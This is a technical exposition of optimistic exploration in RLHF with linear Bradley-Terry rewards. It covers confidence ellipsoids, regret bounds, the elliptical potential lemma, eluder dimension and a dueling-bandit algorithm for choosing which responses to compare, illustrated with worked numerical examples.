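# Optimistic exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback with linear rewards

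## Learning from human comparisons and the need to explore

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Software fits a numerical score, called the reward, to many such choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

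Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters which answers people compare. Optimistic exploration is a rule for choosing them. The learning algorithm assigns each answer the highest reward consistent with the judgements so far, and favours answers that score well. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, theorists can prove that this rule finds a near-optimal model after a limited number of comparisons. That number depends on the number of features, not the number of possible answers.

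### From a comparison to a trained model

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. A language model gives each possible response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, so reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy. RLHF starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on good answers written by people.

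Most of the theory describes the human judge with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Judges split evenly between two responses of equal reward, while a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. How often judges disagree therefore indicates the size of the gap. But the formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no preference, so comparisons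 can determine rewards only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose people preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$ for prompt $x_i$, in $n$ comparisons. The usual estimate is the reward function that makes those choices most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

Training a policy to maximise $\hat r$ and nothing else tends to end badly. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to avoid answering at all. The estimate also contains errors, and strong optimisation pressure moves the policy towards text where the errors are favourable. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

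$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces; it is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the price. For any reward $r$ the best policy has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

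$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y')/\beta)}.$$

Increasing a response's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its weight by $e$, about 2.7. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that InstructGPT worked best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02. When $\beta$ is 0.02, increasing the reward by 0.1 multiplies the weight by about 148, so a modest error in the estimated reward can cause a very large error in the policy.

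### The linear reward assumption

The theorems need some restriction on what $r^*$ can look like. The most common one is that it is linear in known features:

$$r^*(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^d \theta^*_j\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

The feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ represents a prompt and a response as $d$ numbers, using a fixed rule that the learner knows in advance, while the weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. Papers also bound the length of both vectors, which limits the difference between any two rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the linear reward assumption reduces reward learning to logistic regression on the feature differences $\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$.

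In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) take a language model's $\phi$ from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, and fit only a new last layer. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run the response through a frozen network and average the last-layer hidden states (the internal numbers from which the network predicts its next token) over the tokens of the response. A fixed random projection then reduces that average to $d$ numbers. What the network has learned about language is contained in $\phi$, so in the linear model the human comparisons determine only $\theta$.

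Reward models used in practice have a similar form. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that developers usually take the fine-tuned network, remove the layers that produce next-token probabilities, and add either a single neuron or a small network that outputs one number. If they add a single neuron and freeze the rest of the network, the reward is linear in the network's features, plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's reward training could also adjust the features, and say that they hold $\phi$ fixed to simplify the analysis.

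Theorists accept this idealisation because it lets a learner generalise. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that if the reward of one option gives no information about any other, losses must grow with the number of options. That would make the problem hopeless, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100. A linear reward has only $d$ unknowns. A comparison between two recipes can improve the estimate for two legal memos if the feature differences within the two pairs point in a similar direction. A covariance matrix of past differences records which directions the comparisons have tested.

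### Fixed datasets and fresh comparisons

Offline RLHF uses a dataset collected beforehand. In online RLHF, the model being trained writes new responses, people (or another model in their place) compare them, and the next version of the model learns from the enlarged dataset. Li and Yan wrote in September 2025 that most implementations are offline, and Zhang and colleagues described the field the same way in 2026. Some large developers have long used an approach between the two. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta, which typically repeated the process weekly and had raters compare output from the newest models. For Llama 2, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the training mix throughout.

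In each round, an online algorithm draws a prompt, chooses two responses, obtains the judgement, refits the reward, and updates the policy. How it chooses the two responses determines how it explores. The simplest method, greedy sampling, draws both from the policy that is best for the current reward estimate.

An invented example with one prompt and three responses shows how greedy sampling can fail. Let the true rewards be 0 for response A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The reference model gives A and B probability 0.495 each and C only 0.01, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The early comparisons involved only A and B, so the learner has estimated the gap between them correctly but left its estimate for C at a default of 0. The resulting Gibbs policy produces B more than 99.99% of the time and C about once in a million draws. When both responses are drawn from this policy, C appears in roughly one comparison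 in 545,000. People would prefer C to B 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons between them would be enough to reveal the mistake. But greedy sampling almost always compares A with B, or B with itself, and more data of that kind cannot correct the estimate for C.

*Foundations* gives a simpler version in which the learner sees rewards directly. One option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its first try, and the learner never chooses it again. This happens because feedback is partial, so the learner sees only the reward of the option it chooses. If it saw both rewards in every round, its averages would soon correct the mistake.

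Language models sample their responses at random, so they explore somewhat even without a deliberate exploration bonus. Xie, Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) that it can be far too little. They analyse the online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example with two possible responses, the reference model rarely produces the better one, and with constant probability every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds. At $\beta = 0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds. Whether a KL-penalised learner needs a deliberate bonus is still in dispute. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that greedy sampling keeps total losses nearly logarithmic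 in the number of rounds, though with a factor exponential in $1/\beta$.

### Pessimism and optimism

The reward of an unfamiliar response may be high or low. How a learner should treat it depends on whether anyone can check, and a decomposition that Xiong and colleagues use makes the reason precise. Let $\hat\pi$ be the Gibbs policy for an estimated reward $\hat r$, and $\pi^*$ the Gibbs policy for the true one. Then

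$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*].$$

The first term measures how far the estimate undervalues the responses the best policy would give, and the second measures how far it overvalues the responses the learner's own policy gives.

With a fixed dataset, overvaluation is the harder problem. The learner chose $\hat\pi$ because $\hat r$ was high there, so it tends to favor responses whose rewards are overestimated, and no new data will correct the errors. Pessimism replaces each estimate with a lower bound that holds with high probability, measured against a common baseline because only differences matter. With this bound as $\hat r$, we have $\hat r \le r^*$ when the bound holds, so the second term cannot be positive. The remaining loss is small if the dataset covers the responses a good policy would produce. Zhu and colleagues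 construct a case with four responses in which acting greedily on the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset holds. In the same case, the loss of their pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

When fresh comparisons are available, the learner can use an upper bound instead. Then $\hat r \ge r^*$, and the first term cannot be positive. The remaining loss comes from overvaluing responses that the learner is about to produce, and comparing those responses reduces that error. In the three-response example, an optimistic learner that knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 4 assumes C has reward 4, compares it with B, and finds that C wins. If C had been poor, the learner would have lost a few rounds finding out. With a fixed dataset, the same optimism would put C into the final policy without testing it.

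Mei and colleagues write the two principles as a single objective, changing only a sign between them. The objective favours reward estimates under which a high value is achievable when the learner collects new data, and disfavours them when the data are fixed. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the same pairing when the learner must also protect privacy. Applying either principle to policies as large as language models is harder, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how best to do it as an open area of research.

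### Regret and sample complexity

Regret adds up what a learner loses while it learns. With $\pi_t$ for the policy in round $t$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

In the three-response example, each round of greedy sampling loses about 1.6, so regret grows as $1.6\,T$ until C appears. A learner that improves has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so its average loss per round goes to zero. Papers define regret differently, so their bounds may not be comparable. Some leave out the KL penalty, and Zhang and colleagues count the lost probability of winning a comparison instead of lost reward.

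Sample complexity is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs before it can output a policy $\hat\pi$ with $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon$, regardless of the losses incurred during learning. A regret bound implies a sample complexity bound, because a policy picked uniformly at random from the $T$ rounds has expected loss $\mathrm{Regret}(T)/T$. If regret is at most $C\sqrt T$, then $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to bring the expected loss down to $\varepsilon$, and halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many. If regret grows only like $\log T$, the number needed grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$. A developer who pays raters and releases only the final model will care mostly about sample complexity, while regret matters more when the raters are also the users.

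### From bandits to RLHF

Optimism comes from the study of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Li and Yan trace the principle to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm plays the arm with the highest sum of average reward and error margin. An arm's margin shrinks as the learner plays it. With $A$ arms, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithmic factors, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that this rate is the best possible in the worst case.

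In 2009 Yue and colleagues studied dueling bandits, in which the learner picks two arms and finds out only which one won. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the optimal regret for $K$ arms over $n$ rounds as order $(K/\Delta)\log n$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between one half and any arm's probability of beating another. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) applied upper confidence bounds to the estimated win probabilities and also obtained logarithmic regret.

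RLHF theory added prompts, very large response sets and eventually the KL penalty. According to Xiong and colleagues, papers from 2020 and 2021 covered online learning with small finite state spaces, and the first results for general function classes followed in 2022. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao studied the offline problem with linear rewards, and Xiong's group analysed the KL-penalised objective both offline and online. In May 2024, three groups, including Xie and colleagues and Mei and colleagues, independently proposed building optimism into the language model's training objective. Li and Yan have since shown, using their own three-response examples, that optimism about single responses is not enough if the algorithm then compares the wrong pair. One such method can keep missing the best response for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range divided by $\beta$.

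## Estimating a linear reward and measuring its uncertainty

An optimistic learner must estimate the reward of a response and how far the true reward could lie above that estimate. If the reward is linear, it can compute both from the same comparisons. The weight vector that fits the comparisons best gives the estimate, and the range of other vectors that fit almost as well shows how far off the estimate could be.

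### Fitting the weights

Let $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')$ be the feature difference in comparison $i$. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the judge preferred $y_i$ and 0 if the judge preferred $y_i'$. The log-likelihood of a weight vector $\theta$ is

$$\ell_n(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[o_i \log \sigma(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle) + (1-o_i)\log \sigma(-\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\Big].$$

Only feature differences appear here, so a feature that depends on the prompt alone, such as the prompt's length, cancels out, and no number of comparisons can determine its weight. Comparisons also can't determine the component of $\theta$ in any direction perpendicular to all the feature differences. Xiong and colleagues subtract a reference vector from $\phi$, typically the average features of the reference model's responses, which gives the reference model an average reward of zero. Non-linear rewards have the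 same limitation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the error in reward differences, and the bound gets worse when the comparisons connect the responses poorly.

Maximising $\ell_n$ alone can fail when data are scarce. If one response has won all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward goes to infinity. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, begin with a period of random comparisons to make the estimate well behaved. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace that period with a penalty on long weight vectors, which also works when the available responses change from round to round:

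$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\; \ell_n(\theta) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \big(o_i - \sigma(\langle\hat\theta,z_i\rangle)\big)z_i = \lambda\hat\theta.$$

The bracketed term in the second equation is the difference between the judge's choice and the estimated probability of that choice. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, and standard optimisation methods find it quickly.

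Suppose one prompt has three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, with features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Response $c$ always has reward 0, so it serves as the baseline. Judges preferred $a$ to $c$ in 65 of 100 comparisons and $b$ to $c$ in 3 of 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the equation for $\hat\theta$ splits into $65 - 100\,\sigma(\theta_1) = \theta_1$ and $3 - 4\,\sigma(\theta_2) = \theta_2$, whose solution is about $(0.593, 0.505)$. Without the penalty, the weights would be $\log(65/35) = 0.619$ and $\log 3 = 1.099$. The penalty hardly changes the first weight but more than halves the second, because four comparisons provide little information relative to a penalty of $\lambda = 1$. If $b$ had won all four, the unpenalised weight would be infinite and the penalised one about 1.04.

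### Uncertainty in each direction

After $n$ comparisons the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

In the example, $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(101, 5)$, where each diagonal entry is 1 plus the number of comparisons along that axis. The uncertainty of a feature difference $z$ is $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$.

| Pair | Feature difference | Estimated reward difference | Uncertainty |
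|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $c$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.593 | $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.100$ |
| $b$ against $c$ | $(0,1)$ | 0.505 | $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.447$ |
| $a$ against $b$ | $(1,-1)$ | 0.088 | $\sqrt{1/101+1/5} = 0.458$ |

No judge has compared $a$ with $b$, but the comparisons with $c$ link them, and the estimate predicts that $a$ would win 52% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty about that pair comes from $b$. The matrix depends on which pairs the judges saw and not on which option won, so a learner can calculate, before requesting a comparison, how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

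Xiong and colleagues explain the formula as a ratio. Take two candidate weight vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Their disagreement about past comparisons, plus a small term from the penalty, is

$$\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_{\Sigma}^2 = \lambda\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n \langle\theta_1-\theta_2, z_i\rangle^2,$$

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their disagreement about a new pair satisfies

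$$|\langle\theta_1-\theta_2,z\rangle| \le \|\theta_1-\theta_2\|_{\Sigma}\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The uncertainty is therefore the largest possible ratio of new disagreement to past disagreement. Two vectors that differ by 1 in the second weight disagree by 1 when comparing $b$ with $c$ and by $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ over the past data, so the ratio for this pair is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.447$.

The learner now needs a bound on how far $\hat\theta$ can be from $\theta^*$. The confidence ellipsoid is the set of vectors within a confidence radius $R$ of the estimate, $\{\theta : \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma \le R\}$. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the error in any estimated reward difference is at most $R\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. In the example, the ellipse is centred at $(0.593, 0.505)$ and is 4.5 times as long along $b$'s axis as along $a$'s. The idea comes from work on bandits with non-linear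 feedback by Filippi and colleagues (2010) and Faury and colleagues (2020). *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same ellipsoid when people compare whole sequences of actions.

### What sets the confidence radius

Write $\varepsilon_i = o_i - \sigma(\langle\theta^*,z_i\rangle)$ for the noise in comparison $i$. Substituting this into the equation for $\hat\theta$ and rearranging gives

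$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,z_i\rangle) - \sigma(\langle\theta^*,z_i\rangle)\big]z_i + \lambda(\hat\theta-\theta^*) = \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i z_i - \lambda\theta^*.$$

The left side contains errors in probabilities, and the learner wants errors in rewards. If the sigmoid has slope at least $\kappa$ over the possible reward differences, an error of $u$ in a reward difference changes the probability by at least $\kappa u$. With $\|\theta^*\| \le B$, this leads to

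$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac1\kappa\Big(\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i z_i\Big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} + \sqrt\lambda\,B\Big).$$

The factor $1/\kappa$ appears because the proof treats every comparison as if it lay on the flattest part of the sigmoid, which makes the bound loose when some preferences are one-sided. The slope bound has to hold at $\hat\theta$ as well as at $\theta^*$, so Xiong and colleagues search only among vectors of length at most $B$. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) instead projects the estimate back into the allowed set, and its explicit radius combines $d$, $\delta$ and $1/\kappa$ in much the same way.

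The radius depends on the dimension and the confidence level because the choices are noisy. A yes-or-no choice has variance at most 1/4. For pairs fixed in advance, the expected squared length of the noise term is at most $d/4$, about 1/4 for each direction. A bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ needs an extra $\log(1/\delta)$ term. For a fixed dataset, Xiong and colleagues therefore use a radius of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/\kappa^2 + \lambda B^2}$.

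An online learner chooses its next pair after seeing earlier outcomes, so later $z_i$ depend on earlier noise and this calculation no longer applies. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved an inequality in 2011 that still works, and *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) restates it. For feature differences of length at most 1 it gives

$$R_n = \frac1\kappa\left(\frac12\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta + d\log\Big(1+\frac{n}{\lambda d}\Big)} + \sqrt\lambda\,B\right).$$

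That paper calls the extra factor of $\log n$ beside $d$ "the price of adaptivity". It cites a 2023 result by Lattimore that no better bound is possible in general when an adversary can choose the pairs.

These constants are large. In the example, with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is 0.197 and the radius $R$ is 14.6. The error bound is then 1.45 for $a$ against $c$ and 6.5 for $b$ against $c$. Both bounds are useless, because $B = 1$ already implies that neither difference exceeds 1. A textbook 95% interval for 65 wins in 100 is about ±0.41. Higher confidence increases the radius only slightly, to 16.9 at $\delta = 0.001$. Di and colleagues weaken the penalty by a factor $\kappa$, which removes $1/\kappa$ from the term $\sqrt\lambda B$ and would reduce $R$ from 14.6 to 10.5. In their simulations they tuned the radius of every algorithm for best performance. The formula is more useful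 for showing how fast the error bound shrinks. Once the learner has tested a direction $m$ times, the bound there falls like $1/\sqrt m$, up to the logarithm.

### The elliptical potential lemma

A learner that keeps comparing uncertain pairs cannot stay uncertain for long. To see why, follow the determinant of $\Sigma$, which is 505 in the example. Another comparison of $b$ with $c$ raises it to 606, a factor of $1.2 = 1 + 0.447^2$. Another comparison of $a$ with $c$ raises it only to 510. In general a comparison multiplies the determinant by $1+\|z\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, so every uncertain comparison makes it grow substantially. But $T$ feature differences of length at most 1 cannot raise it above $(\lambda+T/d)^d$. Taking logarithms gives the elliptical potential lemma:

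$$\sum_{t=1}^T \min\big(1,\|z_t\|^2_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}\big) \;\le\; 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ includes only the comparisons made before round $t$. A learner can therefore meet truly uncertain directions in only about $d\log T$ rounds. If uncertainty stayed at 1, the left side would grow like $T$, which soon overtakes any multiple of $\log T$.

Xiong and colleagues use a version that counts the rounds in which uncertainty exceeds a threshold $c$. The count is at most

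$$\frac{3d}{\log(1+c^2)}\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda\log(1+c^2)}\Big),$$

however long the learner runs. With $d=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $c=0.5$, the limit is 45 rounds. A learner that tests only the two axes passes the threshold after three comparisons on each, or six rounds in total, so the limit is generous. At the scale of a language model the numbers are less comfortable. A feature vector with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3-8B, allows about 94,000 rounds above the threshold, and testing the axes one at a time would already use 12,288.

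The lemma holds for any sequence of pairs, even one that an adversary picks, but its sum includes only the uncertainty of pairs that the learner compares. Greedy sampling can therefore satisfy the lemma while some direction stays untested, as response C did in the earlier three-response example. The algorithm must choose pairs so that large uncertainty leads to a comparison.

### From linear rewards to the eluder dimension

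The ratio of new disagreement to past disagreement also makes sense when rewards are not linear. For a reward function $f$ and a pair $p = (x,y,y')$, let $\Delta_f(p) = f(x,y)-f(x,y')$. A pair $p$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier pairs $p_1,\dots,p_n$ if two functions $f$ and $g$ in the class satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\Delta_f(p_i)-\Delta_g(p_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\Delta_f(p)-\Delta_g(p)|>\varepsilon.$$

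In that case the two functions nearly agree on everything seen so far but disagree on the new pair, and the ratio is above 1. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2022) defines it as the length of the longest sequence in which every element is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the ones before it, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$. It therefore counts how many times a learner that has fitted all its past data can still be wrong about a new pair.

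*A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) gives an eluder dimension of order $d\log(B/\varepsilon)$ for linear functions with weights of length at most $B$, which matches the elliptical potential lemma. The dimension can be as large as the number of responses if every response has its own unrelated reward, and exponentially large for neural networks, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

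A non-linear reward class also needs a substitute for the confidence ellipsoid. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the summed squared errors of the maximum-likelihood reward on past pairs by a constant times $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ measures the size of the class. (The printed constant is $2e$, but the slope bound of $1/(2e)$ enters squared, so the constant should be $4e^2$.) Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a threshold of the maximum. They define the uncertainty of a pair as the largest difference between any two remaining functions' predictions for it.

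The sigmoid causes a further difficulty when likelihoods replace squared errors. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that the eluder dimension of logistic models, measured by expected log loss, can grow exponentially with the reward scale. The exponent in their explicit bound is the smaller of the reward scale and $d-1$, divided by 4,300. The bound exceeds $d-1$ only when the reward scale and $d-1$ are both above 50,000, so it shows that exponential growth is possible in principle but has little bearing on realistic rewards. They bring the dimension back to order $d$ times a logarithm by counting surprises only among models already close to the truth.

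Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that in models of this kind, the learner's losses before it reaches that neighbourhood grow linearly with $T$, which would make the guarantee empty. For the logistic case, the corrected manuscript of Bakhtiari and colleagues gives a bound whose corresponding term is only polylogarithmic in $T$, though exponential in the reward scale. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to comparisons and similarly find that the number of rounds with large errors grows logarithmically with $T$. These results are evidence against the objection, at least for logistic models.

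### Sharper bounds and estimators that do not refit

For linear rewards, Faury and colleagues found in 2020 how to keep $1/\kappa$ out of the radius. They weight each comparison by the slope of the sigmoid where it actually lies:

$$H_n(\theta) = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

The slope $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ is also the variance of the judge's choice, so a one-sided comparison carries little information about rewards but also little noise. The two effects cancel when uncertainty is measured with $H$. At the estimate in the example, $H$ is about $\mathrm{diag}(23.9, 1.94)$, and the uncertainties become 0.204 for $a$ against $c$ and 0.718 for $b$ against $c$. The first is close to the textbook standard error of 0.21. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) restates the resulting radius, which depends on $d$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and the length of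 $\theta^*$. It also gives a variant by Abeille and colleagues that replaces the ellipsoid with a threshold on the likelihood. Ellipsoids are easier to optimise over but wider. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) attributes extra factors of the parameter bound in its own result to using an ellipsoid.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improves the analysis for fixed datasets. The earlier bound by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao contains a term $\lambda B^2$ that stays constant as data accumulate unless $\lambda$ shrinks. The new bound removes this term but gains a factor of $(\lambda+\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures how well the data cover their least-tested direction. The factor is 1.25 in the example and infinite if the judges leave any direction untested. The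 change matters more for non-linear rewards, because the earlier error bound stays above zero even with unlimited data. The proof assumes independent samples, so it does not cover a learner that chooses pairs based on past results.

Online learning also has a computational problem. Refitting $\hat\theta$ after every comparison means going through all the past data each time, which takes time of order $T^2\log T$ over $T$ rounds. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, update the estimate from the newest comparison alone:

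$$\tilde\theta \;\leftarrow\; \tilde\theta - \eta\,\tilde H^{-1}\big(\sigma(\langle\tilde\theta,z\rangle)-o\big)z,$$

followed by a projection into the allowed set. Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\tilde H$ is the slope-weighted matrix, including the newest comparison. The matrix summarises the past, so the learner can discard each comparison after using it, and total time grows only like $T$. The proved radius, measured with the slope-weighted matrix, is of order $\sqrt d\,(\log(t/\delta))^2$. Converted to $\Sigma$, it is of order $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$, against $\sqrt d/\kappa$ for the standard analysis of maximum likelihood.

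Li and colleagues tested the estimator on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 6,400 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. Each method either drew its pairs at random or chose them based on uncertainty.

| Pairs | Estimator | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood | 69.51% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Random | One-pass | 68.97% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
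| Uncertain | Maximum likelihood | 69.82% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
| Uncertain | One-pass | 70.43% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

The one-pass estimator is clearly faster, by a factor of three. The accuracies differ by about as much as they vary across the five runs, and with random pairs the one-pass estimator was slightly less accurate. A full matrix for 4,096 features would have nearly 17 million entries, so the implementation approximates the matrix step without storing the matrix.

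The experiment provides little evidence about the proved radius. With 4,096 features and $B$ and the feature length both 1, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of about 1.1 million, while 6,400 comparisons can add at most 6,400 to the matrix in any direction, so the guaranteed confidence set would be almost as wide as before the first comparison. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) also updates its ellipsoid online, after an initial exploration phase, and reduces the logarithmic factor to a square root. Its $\lambda$ is $144d$ times the number of outcomes, or at least 590,000 for 4,096 features.

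## How optimism picks responses to compare and why regret stays small

In the example, the estimated rewards measured against $c$ are 0.593 for $a$ and 0.505 for $b$, so a greedy learner prefers $a$. An optimistic learner adds the error bound to each estimate. For illustration, we use a confidence radius of 1, because the theorem's value of 14.6 would make the error bounds larger than the estimates. The optimistic rewards are then 0.593 + 0.100 = 0.693 for $a$ and 0.505 + 0.447 = 0.952 for $b$. The optimistic learner prefers $b$, which has a slightly lower estimate but has been in only four comparisons.

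This selects $b$, but a comparison needs two responses. Comparing $b$ with itself would teach the learner nothing, while comparing it with $c$ would be informative but would show the user a response that is almost certainly poor. The algorithms in this section differ mainly in how they choose the pair.

### The algorithm step by step

Theorists call this problem a linear contextual dueling bandit, where the prompt is the context and a duel is a comparison between two responses. One standard optimistic algorithm performs the same six steps in each round $t$.

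1. The learner receives a prompt $x_t$ and its possible responses.
2. It fits $\hat\theta_t$ to all comparisons so far by penalised maximum likelihood, and computes $\Sigma_t$ and the confidence radius $R_t$.
3. As the first response $y_t$ it takes the one with the highest estimated reward.
4. As the second response $y'_t$ it takes the strongest challenger, the response $y$ that maximises
$$\langle\hat\theta_t,\phi(x_t,y)\rangle + 2R_t\,\|\phi(x_t,y)-\phi(x_t,y_t)\|_{\Sigma_t^{-1}}.$$
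5. A judge says which of the two is better.
6. With $z_t = \phi(x_t,y_t)-\phi(x_t,y'_t)$, the learner sets $\Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + z_tz_t^\top$.

In the example, the first response is $a$. The challenger scores are 0.593 for $a$, 0.505 + 2 × 0.458 = 1.421 for $b$ and 0 + 2 × 0.100 = 0.199 for $c$, so the learner compares $a$ with $b$.

Whichever response wins, the comparison reduces the uncertainty about that pair from 0.458 to 0.417. In general, comparing a pair with uncertainty $u$ reduces that uncertainty to $u/\sqrt{1+u^2}$. The uncertainty about $b$ against $c$ also falls, from 0.447 to 0.409, because the learner already knows the reward of $a$ quite well, so comparing $b$ with $a$ is almost as informative as comparing $b$ with $c$.

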